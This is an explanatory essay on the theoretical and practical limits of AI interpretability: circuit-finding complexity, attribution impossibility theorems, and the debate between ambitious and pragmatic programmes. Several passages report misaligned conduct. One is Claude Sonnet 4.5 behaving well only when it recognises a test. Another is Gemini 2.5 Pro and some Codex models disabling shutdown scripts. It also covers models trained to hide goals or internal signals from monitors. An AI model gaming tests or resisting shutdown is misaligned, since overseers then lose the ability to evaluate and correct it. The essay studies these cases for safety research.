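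### The smallest circuit

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies the inside of the network instead of its inputs. It calls a set of neurons a sufficient circuit if the set gives the same output as the full network when we remove all the other neurons. A local circuit has to do this for a given input, and a global one for every possible input.

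Deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most a given size is NP-complete in the local case and Σ₂ᵖ-complete in the global case. The global problem is harder for circuits, the opposite of the result for input features in neural networks, because we can check a local circuit by running it once but must rule out failure on every input to check a global one. A network can also have many different circuits that work (the XOR network has 85), so we can't rely on the uniqueness that shortened the global search for input features.

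The problem remains hard in shallower networks, and even when we accept a circuit slightly larger than the smallest. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one arbitrarily close to it in relative size. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out fast methods that find the smallest circuit with high probability rather than certainty.

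They did find that a related problem, finding a circuit that works and one neuron it can't do without, is easy in the local case. We can delete neurons one at a time until the output changes. The circuit just before the last deletion works, and it needs the neuron we deleted last. But the rest of its neurons may be useless, and if the first deletion changes the output, the circuit is the entire network.

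Adolfi and colleagues think current automated methods for finding circuits mostly solve this easier problem. One such method, which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, goes through components one at a time and removes those whose removal has little effect. If two neurons cancel each other out, removing either one changes the output, so the method keeps both, although it could have removed them together. Adolfi and colleagues suggest this explains why such methods return circuits that are too large or that fail on new inputs. That is plausible, but too few test inputs or a badly chosen threshold could also cause a method to fail, and the theorems don't establish which cause is more common.

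Some useful questions are easy to answer. For example, we can find neurons that are active on every text in one set and on none in another by running the network on both sets and comparing the activations.

These results assume that removing a neuron means setting it to zero and that the circuit's output must exactly match the full network's. The test of the GPT-2 circuit for choosing between "Mary" and "John" differed on both points. But the problem remains hard if we replace activations with those from other inputs instead of zeros. The proofs cover feed-forward networks. Transformers contain feed-forward layers, so Adolfi and colleagues expect the proofs to be relevant to searches for circuits of neurons in LLMs.

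### What attribution scores can't tell us

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that a positive SHAP or integrated-gradients score does not imply that increasing the feature would increase the output, and that a score of zero does not imply that changing the feature would have no effect. People often interpret the scores in these ways.

Suppose two models score loan applications using only the applicant's income. The first gives one point per €1,000. The second gives two points per €1,000 up to €30,000, then subtracts two points for each further €1,000. Both models give 40 points to an applicant who earns €40,000 and 0 to someone with no income. If the baseline is an income of 0, SHAP and integrated gradients attribute 40 points to income for both models, because the attributions must add up to the difference between the applicant's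 score and the baseline score. Yet earning another €1,000 would raise the first model's output to 41 and lower the second's to 38.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a limit on any attribution method with two properties. First, the scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score must depend only on its own function. For any score from such a method and any behaviour near the input, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains a model with both that score and that behaviour, so the score doesn't rule out any local behaviour.

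They express this as a hypothesis test. Someone uses the scores to decide whether raising a feature raises or lowers the output. Specificity is the guaranteed chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of rejecting it when the second is true. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for each. These guarantees must hold for every model in the class, so a rule could work for many models and still do no better than a coin toss by this measure.

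A plain gradient gives the right answer for both loan models (1 and −2), because it measures how the output responds to small changes in the input and doesn't depend on a baseline. But gradients can mislead in other cases, as they did for the filter.

The theorem requires features that can take more than a few values. The numbers in a token's embedding meet this requirement, but a word that is either present or absent does not, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to the usual way of using SHAP on text. The same problem can still occur there, because two filters can have the same Shapley scores for a message with all three words even if only one of them would let the message pass once the sender removes C.

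Bilodeau and colleagues also looked beyond the worst case. For a simple family of curves with a random coefficient, the score had the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on the images. The experiments didn't include language models.

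Their alternative is to decide exactly what we want to know and then run the model enough times to find out. Suppose we want to know whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten pixels where a watermark appears. If its output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect this sensitivity over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, but many questions about LLMs are much simpler. For example, to find out whether an answer depends on one sentence in the prompt, we can delete the sentence and run the model again.

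Scoring features in groups may also help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring each feature separately can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, but gives a positive result for methods that score groups.

### Explanations shorter than the model

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) measures the complexity of a function by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. If an explanation is simpler than the model by more than a small constant, the two must give different outputs for at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the explanation's program would also compute the model, so the model couldn't be more complex than the explanation.

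We can't tell from the theorem how many inputs the explanation gets wrong or how often they occur. The theorem also compares the explanation's length with the length of the shortest program for the model, not with the amount of data in its weights. If the network that adds modulo 113 gets every sum right, "add the numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113" describes its answers exactly, however many weights it has. This doesn't describe how the network finds the answers, but the theorem concerns only outputs. No general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, so we don't know how short an exact description of an LLM could be. A very short description is probably impossible because an LLM has memorised so many unrelated facts.

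Rao treats program length as a measure of how hard a function is to understand, which seems doubtful. A telephone directory can't be compressed into a short program, but anyone can look up a number in it. A program of a few lines can be almost impossible to follow.

Another of Rao's results concerns functions whose output can't change abruptly. We can approximate such a function by dividing the input space into small cells and storing one output for each. With ten cells along each dimension, a three-dimensional space has 1,000 cells and a 100-dimensional space has 10¹⁰⁰. Not every function needs an explanation that large, since a function that always returns the same number can be described by that number alone.

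Some of the stronger claims don't hold as stated. According to one theorem, if a yes-or-no function is random, any explanation even modestly simpler than the function will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. But a simpler program could store the outputs for 60% of the inputs and answer "yes" to the rest. It would be wrong on about half of the remaining 40%, or about 20% of all inputs.

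Rao also claims that local explanations need very little information even when they cover a fairly large region. The proof divides the region into cells but doesn't count the information needed to store the cells' outputs. We can still make the weaker claim that, for a given length, the best local explanation has a worst-case error no larger than that of the best global one, because we can always use the global one locally.

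From these results, Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error. This follows if "negligible" means no error on any input and we limit how complex an explanation can be. But if it means a low average error, an explanation can be wrong on one input and still meet that standard.

### Trained networks and approximate answers

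A good reply to the results about hard searches is that nobody needs to explain every possible network, and most users would accept an explanation that is nearly right. People regularly solve large NP-complete problems because the cases they meet are easier than the worst ones. Adolfi and colleagues point out that we can convert the search for a small local circuit into a satisfiability problem, for which good solvers exist. The same conversion isn't available for global circuits.

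They also accept that training might produce networks whose circuits are easy to find, but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because current methods often give inconsistent or unfaithful results. These failures are only weak evidence that the networks, rather than the methods, are the problem. Their approximation theorems concern circuits slightly larger than necessary, and don't establish how much easier the search becomes if the circuit's output only has to be close to the network's. Other researchers are still working on finding circuits with guarantees, as in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

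The compact proofs for small transformers show that an approximate explanation of a trained network can save a great deal of work, although small unexplained errors weakened the proofs' guarantees.

The reply works less well against the attribution theorem, because SHAP and integrated gradients also did badly on trained networks and in averages over many models. The better response to that theorem is to test the question directly.

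Rao's main theorem does not rule out approximate explanations, but whether an approximation is good enough depends on who chooses the inputs. If C is rare, the rule "A and B" may be good enough for someone estimating how many ordinary messages the filter will block. But someone trying to get the filter to block harmless messages would look for the missing part of the rule, and could then add C to every harmless message.

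## Are the present limits likely to last?

Some of the present limits probably won't last. Describing the parts of a network takes a great deal of labour, but AI agents have begun to do it. The limits that come from how much detail a language model contains and how long its answers are look more durable. Researchers disagree about which kind matters more. In the first week of December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up on reverse engineering whole networks, and a researcher at OpenAI published an essay urging the field to keep trying.

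### The ambitious case

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, lead author of the study of weight-sparse transformers, compares partial methods to debugging a program by adding print statements. Each statement reveals a few facts, but together they can suggest a misleading picture, whereas a proper debugger quickly exposes wrong assumptions. He also expects future models to look very different from current ones, and someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of knowing when it will stop working.

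Gao thinks the field can measure its progress by simulating activations from written explanations and by removing everything outside a proposed circuit. He says every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests available, so researchers have to use weaker tests.

As evidence of progress, Gao compares two kinds of circuit. The GPT-2 circuit for choosing between "Mary" and "John" has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,600 channels. Circuits in sparse models need only about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviour that he considers roughly as complex. Gao concedes that the comparison is harder because OpenAI trained the sparse models, but not GPT-2, to be readable. He also concedes that neurons picked at random from a sparse model are much less interpretable than those in the selected circuits, and a global explanation would have to cover the random ones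 too. His next target is a readable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's model from 2018. Researchers could learn from it how to build a readable GPT-2.

Cammarata hopes to understand models without retraining them. He argues that understanding one neuron limits what its neighbours could mean, as in a crossword, and that larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. The whole network might then be easier to understand than one part of it, such as the part that produces deception. Cammarata, as quoted by thezvi, reports similar results in models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, but calls the idea that this might be most of what researchers need "highly speculative".

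Checking explanations against each other may be less reliable than checking crossword answers, because a crossword is designed to have one solution. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of explanations that fitted one of the tiny networks they studied. A language model performs many more tasks, which may constrain its explanations more tightly. Still, if researchers use a wrong label to interpret the next neuron, the error can spread and may stay hidden for as long as the labels fit each other.

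Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, wrote on social media that the day Cammarata's essay was published might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he warned more cautiously that Cammarata might be wrong, or right about the finding but wrong about its meaning. thezvi also quotes an observer who noticed that much of the excitement came from OpenAI staff outside interpretability, while specialists, including Gao, thought the essay was merely fine.

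A more basic objection, raised in a comment on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, concerns what "full understanding" would mean. If it means that a person can answer any question about the model, it seems unattainable, because the model has absorbed far more detail about the world than one person can hold. Even if the person can take as long as they like over each question and look up only the relevant parts, they can't be certain of the answer without showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. Someone who has found the rule "A and B" in our spam filter can't be sure that a message with only A will get through until they have ruled out a rule about C.

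The remaining option is to accept good but fallible arguments in place of certainty. The commenter thinks even this is hard in practice, because components compensate for one another, and wonders why anyone would still call it ambitious. This seems to be the best reply to Gao. It suggests that success would look more like a very good partial explanation than a complete one. It doesn't show that his research is a mistake, and the commenter wants most of it to continue.

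### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why the team stopped aiming for near-complete reverse engineering. The obstacles included superposition across layers and self-repair, the kind of compensation that backup heads provided in GPT-2. Self-repair makes the results of interventions harder to interpret. The team also saw no sign that models designed to be readable would become cheap enough to compete with the most capable ones.

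Its experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mattered as well. The team worked on them for much of 2024 and at first measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. The reconstructions improved, but nobody could say what greater accuracy would allow them to do. The team learned much more once it tried SAEs on concrete tasks. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) concludes that SAEs are good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but do worse than simple methods such as linear probes at detecting or changing a concept that researchers already have in mind.

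The errors don't look like harmless noise, since a larger SAE finds new concepts in what a smaller one left out. Google DeepMind's team has come to think that a network contains some legible structure that accounts for the main factors behind its behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect its performance. Most successes so far concern the legible structure. The decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues is consistent with this view, since the pieces it marked as needed left out much of what the model had learned.

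The team now starts from a safety problem, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. Its main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour in tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference from the activations during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this method, which used only one pair of prompts.

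Partial understanding was enough here, which is the pragmatists' main point. But the result isn't conclusive, because the subtracted vector could itself have carried some concept related to misbehaviour and so caused the behaviour it seemed to reveal. Google DeepMind's team doesn't believe this happened, but lists it as something to check. Ruling it out would take a better understanding of the vector. Gao makes the same complaint about safety methods that seem to work for unknown reasons.

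In another example, the team needed no access to the model's internals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving a series of maths problems, learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt included an instruction not to resist. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutting down took priority over the maths, the model always complied.

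Critics think this strategy could leave the hardest problems unsolved. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if researchers judge interpretability by task scores, they will drop work that produces understanding in favor of whatever beats simpler methods. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting the uses of a theory before inventing it. A comment on Gao's essay warns that using an internal signal to correct a model creates training pressure to hide the signal, so a simple detector may stop working just when people rely on it.

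The team accepts part of this. It agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, and it can't rule out that reverse engineering will work with more time. It also points out that a task can test understanding directly. In one such test, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to find it. Such tests answer the first criticism fairly well, but not the one about hidden signals.

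### The sceptical case

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that complex systems can't be compressed into short mechanisms. On this view, better tools won't remove the present limits. Some of the field's founders have had similar doubts. Hyperdimensional quotes Chris Olah as saying that a large part of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

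The field's recent history gives the sceptics some support. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* recounts that by 2024–2025, methods that had worked on artificially simple models were failing on real language models, and teams mapping the same model were getting different results. Features were also vaguer than their labels, and one labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with Nanda, described the field's most ambitious vision as "probably dead".

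The best reply is that we can understand a complex system without compressing all of it. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) makes this argument from biology, where researchers have learned a great deal by studying organisms at several levels of abstraction. Their measurements were imperfect, whereas anyone with a model's weights can record every value and repeat any experiment. Ball's example is the steam engine, which people used long before thermodynamics explained it. Thermodynamics describes the steam by quantities such as temperature and pressure, without following individual molecules.

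If a few quantities summarized a language model the way temperature and pressure summarize steam, a global explanation could be short and still very useful. Nobody has found such quantities, and there is reason to doubt they exist. Averages work for steam because it hardly matters which molecule is where, but in a language model one stored fact can decide the answer to a question, and averaging would lose it. A theory based on averages might explain how models learn or how they represent concepts in general, but not why a particular model gives Lisbon as the location of a particular bridge.

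*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies differently, by pointing to practical improvements the field has already produced. For example, Zeiler and Fergus used an attribution method in 2013 to find a better image classifier, and the discovery of heads that copy repeated phrases led to better designs for another type of language model. These examples answer the claim that interpretability is useless, but they don't address Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument, which is about what an explanation could contain.

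The sceptical argument therefore seems right about complete explanations, but too strong if it means that current methods can't improve much. Barez and colleagues list incompleteness, scalability and whether methods transfer to networks other than transformers among the field's open problems.

### What could ease the limits

Few people have worked on the problem. Eric Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the world had fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers. (Wiblin counts hundreds, presumably including part-time researchers and students.) AI agents could add much more labour than recruitment could. Goodfire already uses them in its research, Google DeepMind's team reports handing some investigations over to them, and Tigges and colleagues' agents wrote neuron descriptions that passed fairly demanding tests in 2026.

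Agents will probably give us nearly complete lists of a model's parts long before they can explain how the parts combine. By a rough calculation, if describing one of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons takes an hour, a single researcher working day and night would need 35 years to describe them all, but 1,000 agents would need less than two weeks. The same neurons form about 94 billion ordered pairs. At an hour per pair, the 1,000 agents would need more than 10,000 years. Most pairs surely don't matter, and an algorithm could discard many of them with little computation, but larger combinations are even more numerous.

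It is also unclear who would understand the result. A description of every neuron in a large model would fill many libraries, so people would have to ask an agent to search it for them. This would not be "full human understanding" as the comment on Gao's essay defines it, which requires that a person can answer questions without delegating to another system. Delegation would be good enough for many purposes if people could check the agent's answers by experiment. But an agent, like a verbaliser, can produce a convincing account that is wrong, and Barez and colleagues discuss safeguards for automated interpretability as a separate topic.

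Open weights now let researchers test their methods on models of very different sizes, from GPT-2 to Kimi K3, and let others repeat the tests. If Cammarata's results hold in Kimi K3, outsiders will be able to read neurons in large models as well as small ones. Sparse training is less certain to help because of its cost, although work from 2026 suggests that people can interpret many individual weights in sparse models. Gao suggests either a sparse counterpart for one narrow behaviour or a network that is only partly sparse. Either would make part of a model readable, which falls short of a global explanation, but that part could be the one that matters most.

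Combining several methods may also work better than using any one alone. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, predicts that researchers will use different methods for different parts of a model. He expects one method for the residual stream, where a concept may need several dimensions, and parameter decomposition for attention. He considers feed-forward layers already fairly tractable. This combination would fill some gaps in attribution graphs, but someone would still have to connect the explanations from each method.

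### What could make them worse

As models grow, their individual parts could become easier to interpret while the whole model becomes harder to interpret. If Cammarata is right, larger models have neurons that are easier to label, but they also have many more of them. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated that even a small model might contain a billion concepts. His company had found about 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet.

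Longer answers are a clearer problem because an attribution graph explains only one token. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, a full account needs 5,000 graphs, or 1.5 million nodes at 300 per pruned graph. A different random draw early on could also have led to different reasoning. When the model acts as an agent, it also receives web pages and program results, whose contents no one can predict from a description of its weights. Google DeepMind's team cites this growth in sampling, conversation and tool use as one reason it abandoned full reverse engineering.

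On the other hand, long reasoning leaves a text that people can read. In the shutdown example, researchers found the problem by reading that text, with less effort than any work on activations would have taken. The text isn't always faithful, but researchers can test what it suggests by changing the prompt, as they did with Gemini.

Reasoning in vectors would remove this advantage. Dilgren and Wiegreffe could decode many of the steps in small models that reason this way, but those models had learned from written solutions. Google DeepMind's team considers detecting deception in such reasoning extremely important, but thinks nobody can study it productively until it is clearer what future models of this kind will look like. If companies adopt vector reasoning because it is cheaper or works better, models could become harder to interpret even as interpretability methods improve.

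Closed weights limit who can study a model's internals. After the Gemini study, the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clarified prompt. Google DeepMind's team had no access to the models' internals, so it could only speculate that models trained for coding treat the shutdown script as another puzzle. This obstacle is a matter of policy and doesn't affect OpenAI's own staff, but it means that outsiders can't check the developer's explanations for many of the most widely used models.

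### Predictions with dates

Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly on a dependable "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. Neither would require a full explanation of a model, just as a doctor can find a tumour without knowing how the whole body works.

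The 2027 goal looks unlikely to be met on the evidence so far. Some detectors, such as the linear probe for harmful requests, are very good, but they depend on researchers knowing what to look for. For problems nobody has anticipated, the main tools are SAEs, attribution graphs and verbalisers. These have found some problems, such as the faulty training data behind Claude's Russian answers, but they fail or mislead too often to find most problems reliably.

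It would also be hard to know whether Anthropic had met the goal. To calculate the share of problems a method detects, we need a list of all the problems, including those no method has found. Researchers can get around this by planting problems in models, though these may be easier to find than natural ones. The longer bet is more plausible, partly because it allows for tools that don't exist yet.

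Ho is vaguer about timing. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, he calls the timeline uncertain but believes researchers can build the necessary tools before superintelligent models are in wide use. Predictions like this depend on methods that may not last. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a summary of an interview with Ho, presents the use of SAEs to resolve superposition as a breakthrough. Cammarata, who works at Ho's company, now says that researchers had misread much of the evidence for superposition. This could be good news for interpretability, but it gives us little reason to trust a schedule based on 2025 methods.

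### Would people still want local explanations?

Even if researchers removed all these limits and could state the full logic of a language model, most people would still ask about their own case. Someone whose message the spam filter has blocked wants to know what to change, and they can learn that from the formula (A and B) or C only by applying it to the message. Goodfire expects doctors and financial firms to need the reasons behind particular answers, and Amodei mentions mortgage decisions, which the law requires lenders to be able to explain. The EU Court of Justice has said that a complex formula isn't an adequate explanation for a customer.

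Local explanations would change, however, because the full formula would let us derive and check the reasons for an output, which methods such as LIME and SHAP can now only estimate. For a message with only C, we could prove that C alone caused the block and that removing it would unblock the message. A message with all three words would still have two sufficient reasons, and even perfect knowledge of the model wouldn't settle which to give the customer.

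Demand for global explanations comes from specialists such as safety teams and biologists. A safety team can't rule out a type of behaviour by examining one prompt at a time. Biologists studying Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, want to extract general knowledge about genomes from it, and Goodfire's researchers have recovered species' positions on the tree of life from its activations. These groups are much smaller than the public that uses chatbots, so local explanations will probably remain more common even if the technical reasons for preferring them disappear.
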